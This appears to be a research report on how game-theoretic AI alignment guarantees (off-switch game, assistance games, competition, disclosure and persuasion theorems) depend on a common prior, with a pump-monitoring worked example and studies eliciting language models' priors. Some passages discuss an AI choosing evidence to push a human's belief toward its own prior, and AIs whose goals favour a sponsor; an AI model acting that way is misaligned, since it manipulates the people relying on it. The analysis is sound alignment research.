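# How game-theoretic alignment guarantees fare when humans and AIs hold different priors

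## What is a common prior, and where does it enter alignment proofs?

Players in a game have a common prior if they all start with the same probability distribution over the possible facts. Researchers have proved many theorems about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people who rely on them want) using game models, which usually give the human and the AI a common prior. Their beliefs can then differ only if they have seen different evidence. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) traces this assumption back at least to John Harsanyi's work on games of incomplete information, and economists often call it the Harsanyi doctrine. Without a common prior, a human and an AI can disagree about the facts even when they have the same information. Economists call such differing priors "heterogeneous priors".

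### One alarm, two posteriors

Suppose an engineer and an AI monitoring system look after a pump, and one of its bearings may have cracked. A state is a full description of the facts that matter, so the two states here are "cracked" and "sound". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the states before seeing any evidence. The engineer's prior probability of a crack is 10%, and the AI's is 50%.

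They run a vibration test. Formally, the test is an experiment, a rule that fixes the probability of each signal in each state. This one raises an alarm 80% of the time if the bearing is cracked and 20% of the time if it is sound, so an alarm is four times as likely with a crack as without one. This factor of four is the alarm's likelihood ratio. After an alarm, each agent multiplies its prior odds of a crack by this ratio, following Bayes' rule. The engineer's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or 30.8%. The AI's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. These updated probabilities are the posteriors.

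| Probability of a crack | Engineer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 50% |
| After an alarm | 30.8% | 80% |
| After silence | 2.7% | 20% |

Neither the engineer nor the AI has made a mistake. They saw the same alarm and agree on how reliable the test is, yet the gap between their beliefs has grown from 40 percentage points to 49. The ratio of their odds stays fixed, with the AI's odds nine times the engineer's in every row of the table, so anyone who knows both priors can work out one party's belief from the other's. *Slow persuasion* (2019), an economics paper about a principal who informs an agent over time, uses this fact to keep its model tractable by tracking the principal's belief and calculating the agent's from it.

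Beliefs affect decisions through expected utility. A utility function gives each action a value in each state, and expected utility weights each value by the probability of that state. Suppose the engineer and the AI agree that replacing the bearing, rather than leaving it alone, is worth +3 if it is cracked and −1 if it is sound. Before the test, the engineer expects replacement to yield 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 and would leave the bearing alone, while the AI expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1.0 and would replace it. Replacement is worthwhile when the probability of a crack is above 25%. Both are above that threshold after an alarm and below it after silence, so they agree on what to do after this test, even though their beliefs still differ widely.

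In a game, each player's outcome also depends on the other players' choices. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player expects to gain by changing only its own. Each player calculates that expectation with a probability distribution, and when priors differ, each uses its own. Modelers also assume that certain things are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Players can have common knowledge without a common prior. The engineer and the AI can have common knowledge that one of them started at 10% and the other at 50%. Economists say that such players agree to disagree.

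### Information, priors and goals

A human and an AI can be at odds in three ways, and the remedies are not the same.

The engineer and the AI may have different information. If both start at 10% and only the AI hears the alarm, the AI moves to 30.8% and the engineer stays at 10%. Once the AI tells the engineer about the alarm, the gap closes completely. Such differences matter even when goals match perfectly. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that knows exactly what a human wants might still lack some fact the human has, and so choose something the human knows to be disastrous.

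They may have different priors, as in the table. Telling each other about the alarm doesn't close this gap, because both have already heard it. *Slow persuasion* describes such a gap as "not rooted in private information", and gives the example of a planner with a prior of 50% and a public with a prior of 20% who want exactly the same thing.

The two parties may instead have different goals. Both might put the probability at 30.8%, but the AI's maker might earn a fee on every bearing it sells. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which diagnostic models' objectives include patients' recovery but also favour a sponsoring company's drugs, a bias that more evidence about the patient does not remove.

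In real cases, different priors can be hard to tell apart from different information. An AI that assigns a 50% probability may have read ten thousand maintenance logs that the engineer hasn't. Part of the apparent difference in priors is then a difference in information, and the engineer should revise their estimate on learning this. People have long disagreed about whether any difference would remain if both had read everything.

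### What the theorems promise

A game-theoretic alignment guarantee is a theorem that the human does at least as well as a stated outcome whenever the AI and the game meet stated conditions. Seven families of results matter here. Agreement theorems bound the number of messages a human and an AI must exchange before their estimates nearly match. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what a rational human wants has no incentive to disable its off switch. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced assistance games, in which the AI is rewarded according to the human's own utility function but has to learn what that function is. The best joint plan can then have the human teach and the AI ask questions. Disclosure theorems give conditions under which an AI that can withhold evidence, but not forge it, will reveal all of it. Persuasion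 theorems bound how far an AI can steer a human by choosing which experiment to run. Competition theorems give conditions under which a person who consults several misaligned AIs does about as well as with one perfectly aligned AI. Joint-control theorems describe what an AI should do when it acts for several people.

### Three steps that need one prior

The common prior usually enters such a model at the first move. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates the off-switch problem using the Harsanyi transformation, in which Nature, a fictitious extra player, moves first and determines how much the robot's proposed action is worth to the human. In the common-prior version, every player knows the single distribution from which Nature draws. A proof can then use that distribution at three different steps.

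One is the adding-up of expectations. The competition theorem of Collina and colleagues shows it plainly. Each AI *i* has a utility function U_i, and the authors assume that some weighted average of these functions, with weights w_i, comes within a small error ε of the user's own utility, up to a constant. In equilibrium no AI expects to gain by switching to the way of conversing that a perfectly aligned AI would choose. That gives one inequality per AI. The proof multiplies each inequality by its weight, adds them together, and then moves the sum inside the expectation:

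Σ w_i E[U_i] = E[Σ w_i U_i]

The bracket on the right is almost the user's utility, so the user ends up within 2ε of what the aligned AI would have provided. But the equation holds in general only if every expectation E is taken over the same distribution. In an example constructed for this report, suppose one AI gains 1 if the bearing is cracked and loses 1 if it is sound, and a second AI has the opposite stake. Their payoffs add up to 0 in both states. If the first AI assigns a crack a probability of 50%, it expects 0, and if the second assigns it 10%, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Their expectations then add up to 0.8 even though their payoffs always add up to 0, which is also how people who disagree can both expect to gain from a bet.

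Another step replaces one party's expectation of the other's belief with the first party's own belief. This is valid under a common prior. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) derives it from the rule of iterated expectation. If Anne and Bob share a prior and will see the same signal, they will have the same posterior. Anne can't expect the signal to move her own belief in a particular direction, so she expects Bob's posterior, on average, to equal her prior.

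The rule fails in the pump example. The AI thinks an alarm and silence equally likely, so it expects the engineer's belief after the test to average ½ × 30.8% + ½ × 2.7% = 16.7%, which is well above the engineer's prior of 10% but well below the AI's 50%. The engineer, who puts the chance of an alarm at only 26%, expects the AI's belief to fall to 35.6% on average. Kartik and colleagues prove that with two states such a forecast always lies between the two priors, and that a more informative test moves it nearer to the forecaster's own. With more states, the result requires some conditions on how the priors and signals are related. Each side therefore expects good evidence to move the other's belief toward its own prior. This matters for any theorem about what an AI will reveal. If the AI and the human share a prior and neither has private evidence yet, the AI cannot expect an experiment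 to raise or lower the human's belief on average. If their priors differ, it can, so it can choose evidence to move the human's belief in a direction it favours.

Readers most easily miss the remaining step, the claim that "the human does well". The proofs calculate how well using the same probabilities that the AI uses to maximise expected value. In the off-switch game, nature draws the value of the robot's action from a distribution, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the robot's initial belief equal to that distribution "for now". They later let the robot's uncertainty depart from the correct Bayesian posterior, and find that the robot produces the most value for its user when the two match. Making the robot less certain than the posterior warrants strengthens its incentive to accept the off switch but makes it less useful.

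A recent persuasion result has the same structure. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI that sees a string of bits and a human who must guess them, where the AI wants as many guesses of 1 as possible. They prove that, whichever of its optimal signalling schemes the AI picks, the human's expected score is at most 3/2 of the score they could expect using the prior alone. It is also never lower than that baseline, since the human can ignore the signal. The AI's optimum, the baseline and the human's score are all calculated from one prior. If the AI and the human hold different priors, each prior gives its own value for the human's expected score, and the true frequencies of the states give a third if neither prior matches them. In the pump case, replacing the bearing before any test gives the engineer an expected gain of 1.0 under the AI's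 prior and an expected loss of 0.6 under the engineer's. Whether the AI maximises the human's expected utility therefore depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it.

### The reweighting identity

A line of algebra connects disagreement about facts with the more familiar problem of misaligned goals. Write p_AI(s) and p_human(s) for the two priors on state *s*, and U(s) for the utility of some action in that state. Multiply and divide by p_human(s):

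E_AI[U] = Σ p_AI(s) U(s) = Σ p_human(s) · [p_AI(s) / p_human(s)] · U(s) = E_human[r · U]

where r(s) = p_AI(s)/p_human(s) is the likelihood ratio between the two priors. The AI's expected utility equals an expectation under the human's prior, with the utility in each state multiplied by r. For the pump, r is 0.5/0.1 = 5 if the bearing is cracked and 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 if it is sound. Replacing the bearing was worth +3 and −1, and the reweighted values are +15 and −5/9. Averaged with the engineer's own probabilities they give 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 5/9 = 1.0, exactly what the AI expected under its prior.

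The identity holds only if p_human is positive in every state that the AI thinks possible. If the engineer had given a crack zero probability, multiplying that by any factor would still give zero, not the AI's positive probability.

So an AI that disagrees about the bearing makes the same choices as an AI that shares the engineer's 10% but gives outcomes in the cracked state nine times as much weight as outcomes in the sound state. The two still choose alike after any signal whose reliability both accept, because the same r works up to a positive factor common to all actions. An auditor who sees only the AI's choices therefore cannot tell which of the two is running the pump. A theorem that tolerates some difference in goals under a common prior can sometimes also cover a difference in priors, if its conditions still hold for the reweighted utility.

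Disagreement about facts is still a special kind of misalignment. The multiplier depends on the state and never on the action, and it is positive wherever both priors are, so it cannot change which action is best within a state. If an engineer opens the housing and finds a crack, both parties want a new bearing, since +3 and +15 are both greater than zero. If there is no crack, both want to leave the bearing alone. As Kartik and colleagues remark, a fully informative experiment makes prior differences irrelevant. By contrast, an AI whose maker earns a fee worth 2 on each replacement has values of +5 and +1, so it will recommend a new bearing even when it can see that the old one is sound. But an experiment can only help if it comes before the decision. An engineer can open a housing, but nobody can inspect the ten-year effects of an economic policy before choosing it, so a disagreement about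 those effects does its harm before the outcome settles it.

### How openly the field states the assumption

Some authors state the common prior explicitly. Collina and colleagues assume in their model section "a commonly known prior distribution" over what the user sees, what the AIs see and the state. In assistance games, the prior is part of the definition. The game starts by drawing the initial state and the human's reward parameters from a distribution P_0, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that both actors know a prior over the possible reward functions. Nayebi observes that this is an implicit common prior. He calls the assumption very strong for human-AI alignment, since nobody can expect an AI to start with the same prior as every person it deals with on every task, and he doubts that it holds even between two humans.

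*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent overview, mentions neither a common prior nor any prior over facts, although it aims to clarify what game theory can formally guarantee "and under which assumptions". It surveys dozens of methods and sorts games by their players, utilities, information, strategies, equilibrium and dynamics. Its central guarantee concerns two language-model policies that answer the same prompts, with a model of human preference judging between the answers. In the unregularised version of this game, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. The survey's listed conditions are that the rivals can produce the same range of answers as a reference model and that the two preference probabilities in each comparison sum to one. Even its template for alignment with changing values,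 which lists hidden states, their dynamics, observations and a utility, leaves out anyone's initial beliefs. The survey cites Nayebi's work for its "weak assumptions" without saying that the common prior is among the assumptions he drops.

The omission does little harm to the win-rate theorem itself, because no player in that game has to form a belief about a hidden state, and both policies are scored with the same prompt distribution and preference model. The problem is in the preference data. A person may prefer one answer to another because of what they value or because of what they think is true, but the comparison records only the preference. Cai and colleagues attribute diverse preferences to values that differ between groups. By the reweighting identity, however, two raters with the same values and different priors can produce data that look like a difference in values. A method that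 then looks for a fair compromise between their values would be compromising on a question of fact.

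## Should rational agents share a prior?

John Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68 made the common prior a standard part of game theory, and economists have argued ever since about whether two agents with the same evidence can rationally hold different probabilities. If they can, a theorem about a human and an AI has to allow for that. Otherwise, any such disagreement means one of them has reasoned badly, and a common prior is at least a fair description of how good reasoners behave.

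### One table for everyone's beliefs

Harsanyi wanted to analyse games of incomplete information, in which players don't know each other's payoffs or beliefs. Each player needs beliefs about the facts, about what the other player believes, about what the other player thinks the first one believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi summed up everything a player privately knows and believes in a single label, the player's type. He assumed that chance draws all the types from one distribution, which everyone knows, and that each player sees only their own type.

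The pump example shows how much work this saves. Suppose the engineer and the AI both start at 10%, and only the AI can hear the alarm. One table then holds everything:

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 8% | 2% |
| Sound | 18% | 72% |

An AI that hears the alarm divides 8 by 26 and gets 30.8%. The engineer sees a 26% chance that the AI now believes 30.8% and a 74% chance that it believes 2.7%. The AI can work out that the engineer thinks this, the engineer can work out that the AI can, and the same four numbers determine every further level of beliefs about beliefs. This is why the Harsanyi transformation can turn the situation into an ordinary game.

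Types don't require a common prior, since the engineer and the AI could each have their own table. Harsanyi considered this possibility and called it the "inconsistent case", according to the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), but few economists pursued it. Most assume a common prior without saying so. Aumann points out that anyone who writes "let p be the probability", instead of giving each player a separate p, is already assuming a common prior.

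### Are probabilities personal?

Economists accept that two people can have different utility functions. Yet the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, derives both a person's utilities and their probabilities from that person's choices. Aumann therefore asked why economists treat utilities as personal but probabilities as common. Stephen Morris opened *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) with the same question but, unlike Aumann, argued against assuming a common prior.

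Aumann argues that estimates can be biased, but that it would be silly to call a utility biased because it expresses a taste. People criticise each other for wishful thinking, and they ask experts for probabilities but not for preferences. In Aumann's view, people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for believing different things. He adds that assuming a common prior is practical because it lets economists study the effects of information in isolation.

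The point about experts is weaker than it looks, because people consult experts mostly for having more information. That doesn't imply that two experts who have read the same files must agree.

Morris sorts the arguments for a common prior into appeals to rationality, appeals to learning, and the fear that anything can happen without it. He replies to the first, here and in the slides *Trade and Information* (2009), that the assumption is substantive and does not follow from rationality as economists have traditionally understood it. Savage's axioms require each person's choices to be consistent with each other, but they do not relate one person's beliefs to another's. Aumann partly concedes this, calling the common prior the only element of his model that is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach. He suggests that Savage's system could include it with an extra axiom that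 agents with identical information never bet against each other.

According to the argument from learning, shared experience removes differences in belief. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, describe this as the most common justification for a common prior and set out to test it in a model. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports agreement only on questions that both parties have observed for long enough. It offers little support for agreement about a new kind of pump or an untried policy, which are cases where people would most want an AI's advice.

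The remaining fear is about method. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, write that models with different priors impose "virtually no discipline" on how agents' beliefs relate to each other. Aumann's illustration is a game in which whatever the row player wins, the column player loses:

| Row player's winnings | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
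| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

In this zero-sum game, the row player can guarantee a win of 1 by choosing top, and the column player can limit the loss to 1 by choosing left. Rational players with a common prior make these safe choices. But suppose their priors differ and both avoid the safe choices, each believing they will win 9 with probability 2/3 and lose 9 otherwise. Both then expect to win 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, while switching alone to the safe choice would bring either of them only 2.

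But Aumann was free to pick the priors in that example. Once an analyst fixes them, say at 10% and 50%, the predictions are as definite as any others. Morris also found that many differences in priors produce no trade when traders' signals are private and each trader needs an incentive to report honestly. The objection that "anything can happen" therefore applies to analysts who choose priors to suit their conclusions, and they could choose utility functions the same way.

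### A starting point that never existed

A more radical objection concerns the word "prior". *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul, 1998) considers two readings of Aumann's model and argues that neither supports a common prior. On one reading, the states are only a notation for what people now believe about the facts and about each other. There was never an earlier stage at which people had no information, so it means nothing to say that everyone agreed then. On the other reading, the earlier stage was real, but then the agents must have had beliefs about their own future actions, which Gul thinks is not a Bayesian idea. The objection fits the pump example well, because the engineer was never without information and the AI didn't exist before its training.

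In his reply, also from 1998, Aumann held to the principle that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only", a line that *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes as typical of him. Critics remained, and Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence purely formal and finds it hard to say what the assumption means in substance. Several theorists found that meaning in betting, which people can do now, without any earlier stage.

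### Bets that everyone accepts

In an example constructed for this report, the engineer can sell the AI a contract that pays 100 if the bearing is cracked. Again, only the AI hears the alarm.

Suppose first that both started at 10%, and the price is 30. The AI will buy only after an alarm, when the contract is worth 30.8 to it. An engineer who overlooks this expects to gain 30 − 10 = 20 by selling. But if the engineer realises that a willing buyer must have heard an alarm, the engineer also values the contract at 30.8 and refuses to sell. Changing the price doesn't help. Between 2.7 and 30.8, the AI still buys only after an alarm, so its willingness to buy leads both to value the contract equally. Below 2.7, the AI buys whether or not it heard an alarm, so the engineer would be selling something worth 10 for less than 2.7.

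If the AI's prior is instead 50% and the price is 50, the contract is worth 80 to the AI after an alarm, so it expects to gain 30 by buying. The engineer again infers the alarm, values the contract at 30.8, and expects to gain 19.2 by selling. Both still want the deal, even though they have nothing left to learn from each other.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the general no-trade theorem in 1982. Suppose risk-averse or risk-neutral traders have already made every mutually attractive trade on the underlying facts, and agree how likely each signal is in each state. New private information then cannot make it common knowledge that they all want to trade again, unless they are indifferent. As Morris notes in his slides, this version doesn't require the traders to share a prior over the facts. If an engineer and an AI with priors of 10% and 50% have already placed all the bets they want,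 they gain no reason to bet again when the alarm sounds, as long as they agree on how reliable it is.

A prior covers the reliability of evidence as well as the facts, and a human and an AI can differ over either. In an example from the slides, Alice and Bob agree that two states are equally likely, but Alice thinks her private signal is right 3/4 of the time and Bob thinks it is right 2/3 of the time. They bet on her prediction of the state. Bob pays her 24 if she is right, and she pays him 60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain ¾ × 24 − ¼ × 60 = 3, and Bob expects to gain −⅔ × 24 + ⅓ × 60 = 4 (the slides mistakenly give 2).

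The converse result says that such bets always exist when there is no common prior. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) gives the exact statement. A trade gives each player a payment in each state. It is feasible if the payments never add up to more than zero, and acceptable if every type of every player expects at least zero and some type expects more. With finitely many types, a feasible and acceptable trade exists if and only if no single prior could have generated everyone's current beliefs. Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle showed this implicitly in 1990, Morris proved it in 1991, and Yossi Feinberg found it independently in 1996.

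Dov Samet later gave a geometric proof. For each agent, he took the set of all priors that would have produced that agent's possible beliefs. If the two agents' sets overlap, any point in the overlap is a common prior. If they don't, a flat surface separates them, and its coefficients are the payments of a bet that each agent expects to win. For the pump before any test, each set is a single point, 10% or 50%, and any price between 10 and 50 separates them.

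These proofs answer part of Gul's objection, as Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, show with an example of Gul's own. One person knows whether it is raining. Another doesn't, and puts the probability of rain at either 40% or 50%. The first person doesn't know which, and thinks the two equally likely whatever the weather. No single prior fits. The first person's beliefs require equal weight on the two columns below in both kinds of weather, and the second person would then have to give rain the same probability in each column. Yet there is no event whose probability for both people is common knowledge, other than a certainty, so the agreement theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) has nothing to apply to. Bonanno and Nehring find the hidden disagreement with an asset that pays as follows (their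 figures multiplied by 100):

| | Second person at 40% | Second person at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| Dry | 20 | 2 |

The first person knows the row and expects the asset to be worth 11 in either row. The second knows the column and expects it to be worth 12 in either column (0.6 × 20 in one, 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 in the other). Their different valuations are common knowledge, and both expect to gain from a sale at 11.5. This argument does not refer to an earlier time.

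*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) gives another test that uses only present beliefs. The test starts with one agent's expectation of some quantity, takes the other agent's expectation of that expectation, and keeps alternating. A common prior exists exactly when the limit doesn't depend on who goes first. If the AI starts at 50% and only the AI hears the alarm, the sequence that begins with the AI's probability of a crack converges to 35.6%, while the one that begins with the engineer's stays at 10%.

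Morris points out in his slides that the characterisation makes the no-trade theorem circular as a defence of the common prior. If "common prior" means that no such bet exists, deriving the absence of bets from a common prior proves nothing new. The betting test explains what the assumption means but gives no reason to believe it. The reweighting identity also implies that the test isolates a difference in priors only if each party values money equally in every state.

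### Where the prior came from

The economist Robin Hanson offers a reason for sharing a prior that doesn't depend on bets. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he asks what an agent should think about how it came to have its prior. If someone learned that an experimenter had just altered their brain to make them strongly believe that fleas sing, they would have good grounds to drop the belief.

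Hanson formalises this by imagining each agent at an earlier point, with beliefs about which priors nature will hand out to whom. He calls these beliefs the agent's pre-prior, and he doesn't assume that different agents share one. His only demand, which he calls pre-rationality, is that the agent's prior should equal its pre-prior after it learns who received which prior:

q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

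Here q_i is agent i's pre-prior, p_1 to p_N are the priors nature assigned to the agents, and E is any event. Only agent i's own prior appears on the right, so agent i must believe that its prior varies with the truth and that, once its prior is known, the other agents' priors give no further information about E.

Hanson uses two astronomers to show how much an agent must believe about itself to justify an unusual prior. They have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must think that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in circumstances where one really was more likely, and that the other's prior lacks this property. If either accepts that nature could just as easily have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe, the two priors must be equal. Genes can't justify the difference, because siblings are equally likely to inherit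 a given gene, whatever the size of the universe. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises what an agent with an unusual prior must believe as "my prior had special origins."

An AI is a good test because people know a great deal about where its prior came from. The application that follows is worked out here, not taken from Hanson. Suppose developers train the pump AI twice on the same maintenance logs, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights. One run gives a crack 50% and the other 20%. Pre-rationality requires

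q_AI(crack | the run gave 50%) = 50% and q_AI(crack | the run gave 20%) = 20%.

But the seed is unrelated to the bearing, so the AI must give a crack the same probability in both cases. It can't meet both requirements, and an AI that keeps its 50% only because its seed produced it is not pre-rational.

The part of the AI's prior that comes from the logs, by contrast, does depend on how often bearings crack. If they cracked more often, the logs would record more cracks and training would give a higher number. But this part is really information, and Hanson says that differences in information don't belong in priors. An engineer who knows about the logs can't treat the AI's 50% as noise.

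The argument therefore requires both parties to trace their beliefs to their sources. The engineer should move toward the AI's estimate to the extent that it rests on evidence the engineer lacks, and the AI should take account of the engineer's experience in the same way. The AI should also discard any part of its estimate that comes from the seed or from human raters who happened to reward alarming answers, and the engineer should discard any part that comes from a cheerful temperament. If they still disagree, they must disagree about the origin of a belief, such as whether the logs come from pumps like this one. That is a factual question, and they can investigate it by retraining the AI or checking its forecasts against other pumps.

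This does not prove that the two must share a prior. Hanson's swap argument works best for siblings, because a single process treats them alike. A human's upbringing and an AI's training are different processes, and either party may reasonably think one of them more reliable. Pre-rationality also rules out dependence on the seed but doesn't determine what number should replace 50%. Hanson's earlier standpoint is counterfactual, as he acknowledges, so someone who accepts Gul's objection may refuse to reason from it. Most importantly for alignment, the argument describes what an AI ought to do, but a theorem that assumes a common prior applies only to an AI that has actually made the revision, and nothing in ordinary training guarantees that.

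### Matching beliefs to any finite depth

Perhaps none of this matters in practice, because real reasoners stop after a few levels of "I think that you think". Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proves that a common prior places almost no restriction on finitely many levels. Suppose the players' priors in a finite model have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same states. Then, for any number N, another finite model with a common prior reproduces the players' beliefs about the facts, their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on up to level N.

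In Lipman's example, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives the low value a probability of 2/3, a buyer gives it 1/3, and neither has private information. The owner expects 4/3 and the buyer 5/3, so it is common knowledge that both would gain from a sale at 3/2. To match two levels of these beliefs, Lipman's construction makes four copies of each state, L1 to L4 for low and H1 to H4 for high, and both players regard all eight as equally likely. It then gives them different information:

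| Player | States the player can't tell apart | Probability of low |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | L1, L2, H1 | 2/3 |
| Owner | L3, L4, H2 | 2/3 |
| Owner | H3, H4 | 0 |
| Buyer | L1, H1, H2 | 1/3 |
| Buyer | L2, H3, H4 | 1/3 |
| Buyer | L3, L4 | 1 |

If the true state is L1, the owner gives low 2/3 and the buyer gives it 1/3, as before. The owner thinks L1, L2 and H1 are possible, and the buyer would give low 1/3 in all of them, so the owner is still certain of the buyer's belief. The buyer is certain of the owner's belief for the same reason. The match fails at the third level because the owner can't rule out L2. In L2 the buyer couldn't rule out H3, and in H3 the owner would be certain that the value is high. Each doubling of the number of copies extends the match by one level.

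Lipman argued in a draft, *Approximately Common Priors* (1995), that the common prior is "essentially irrelevant" for "local results", meaning theorems about what holds in a given state that depend on only finitely many levels of belief. Some alignment results are local in this sense. Suppose a robot is certain that a person knows the true value of its proposed action and will block the action exactly when that value is negative. The robot then expects to do at least as well by waiting for the person as by acting or by switching itself off. This follows from what the robot believes about the person, so it doesn't matter how the two formed their beliefs.

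This protection has limits even for claims about the present. It requires the priors to have the same support, so it fails when a human gives zero probability to something the AI considers possible. It also doesn't extend to results that rest on common knowledge, such as the agreement and no-trade theorems, because common knowledge always fails at some level in the copy. It doesn't cover equilibrium behaviour in general either, since matching many levels of belief does not ensure similar strategic outcomes, as Morris's slides note.

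The construction doesn't cover guarantees stated as expected values before any evidence arrives. It reproduces the players' beliefs in one situation, but an expected value averages over all situations. In the original example, the owner and the buyer initially value the asset at 4/3 and 5/3. In the copy, half the states are low, so both initially value it at 3/2. Adding more copies doesn't bring the averages closer to the original values, because half the states are always low. The owner's last group of states, which has no counterpart in the original, also keeps a probability of 1/4 however many copies there are.

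Averages of this kind include the competition theorem's margin of 2ε, the 3/2 limit on how much an AI's signals can improve a human's guesses, and the reward that an assistance game maximises. In the pump example, a common-prior copy would give the AI and the engineer the same expected value for replacing the bearing before the test, so it cannot match both of their original figures.

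## Do human and AI beliefs start apart, and does evidence close the gap?

Researchers have begun to measure the priors of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They have made few direct comparisons with people so far, and some results cast doubt on whether a model has a single prior.

### Eliciting a model's prior

Models often decline to speculate when asked directly about uncertain events. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, therefore borrowed a method from psychology. They told GPT-4 the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. After each answer, a program picked a new age at random between 1 and that answer, then asked again. If the model draws each answer from its posterior, its answers eventually follow its prior distribution, whatever the starting age.

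After 100 such chains of 12 rounds each, GPT-4's most common answers for lifespans, box-office takings, baking times and three other everyday quantities matched those of people in earlier experiments. The spread of answers sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of the pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate but GPT-4 did not. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because they had access only to published graphs of the human data. GPT-4's median date for the arrival of superhuman AI was 2042, compared with 2047 in a 2023 survey of experts.

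The method can also suggest a prior that the model doesn't have. GPT-4 seemed to believe that coins nearly always land all heads or all tails. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model without this belief would give the same result if it merely repeated the proportion it had just seen. After 7 heads in 10 flips, such a model predicts 70 in 100, and the program draws ten new flips from a coin with a 70% chance of heads. Eventually a draw comes up all heads or all tails, and every later draw in the chain is the same. The expected number of heads stays at 7 throughout, so the chain ends at all heads 70% of the time. If the result reflected a real prior, it wouldn't depend on the starting point, so varying the starting point provides a check. For coins, GPT-4o-mini failed this check, while Llama 3.1 70B and two Claude models passed. The Claude models' priors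 centred on a fair coin, and Llama's leaned toward tails. All the models passed on life expectancy.

By contrast, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every model it evaluated was biased toward heads, and that models without instruction training produced heads about 70% of the time. So the measured prior, even for a coin, depends on the model and perhaps on the method.

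Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to remove the evidence. They showed three small models strings of random letters and asked how many places in the alphabet a cipher had shifted them. A random string doesn't favour any of the 26 possible shifts, so any preference must come from the model. Each model had different preferences. Gemma 3 4B concentrated on a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. Cheng and colleagues describe these priors as convenient summaries of behaviour, not objects stored inside the models.

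An AI's predictions also depend on how a question is worded. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) kept a handful of data points fixed and changed only the verbal description of the pattern behind them. This shifted the models' predictions much as a new prior would, and a wrong description misled them. An engineer who rephrases a question about the pump may therefore change the AI's prior, so a theorem about "the AI's prior" has to assume a fixed prompt.

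Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They compiled 210 everyday inferences, such as the step from a drought to the death of the crops, and asked 25 to 30 people to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 100. Eight models that reason at length before answering rated each inference 30 times. Models and people largely agreed on what was very likely or very unlikely, but people often gave ratings in the middle of the scale and models rarely did. The average ratings from a fresh group of people correlated with the first group's at 0.98, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this difference.

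That is evidence of a gap, but not clearly of a gap in priors, because the ratings also reflect what each party knows about droughts and how it uses a scale. All eight models date from 2025. The people varied more among themselves than a model did across repeated answers, so there was no single human prior to match. None of these studies tracks how a person's and a model's beliefs change as both see the same evidence. The 10% and 50% in the pump example are illustrative, and nobody has measured how typical they are.

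### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

The consequences described so far follow from differing priors only if both parties apply Bayes' rule. One test is whether they satisfy the martingale property, which means that they cannot predict the direction of their next revision. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that models violate this property in controlled experiments with synthetic data.

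*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for violations in more ordinary reasoning. Six models worked step by step through forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions on whether to accept conference papers. Another model scored the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the starting belief. The slope should be zero for a Bayesian, but it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts 10 percentage points higher rises by one point more at each step.

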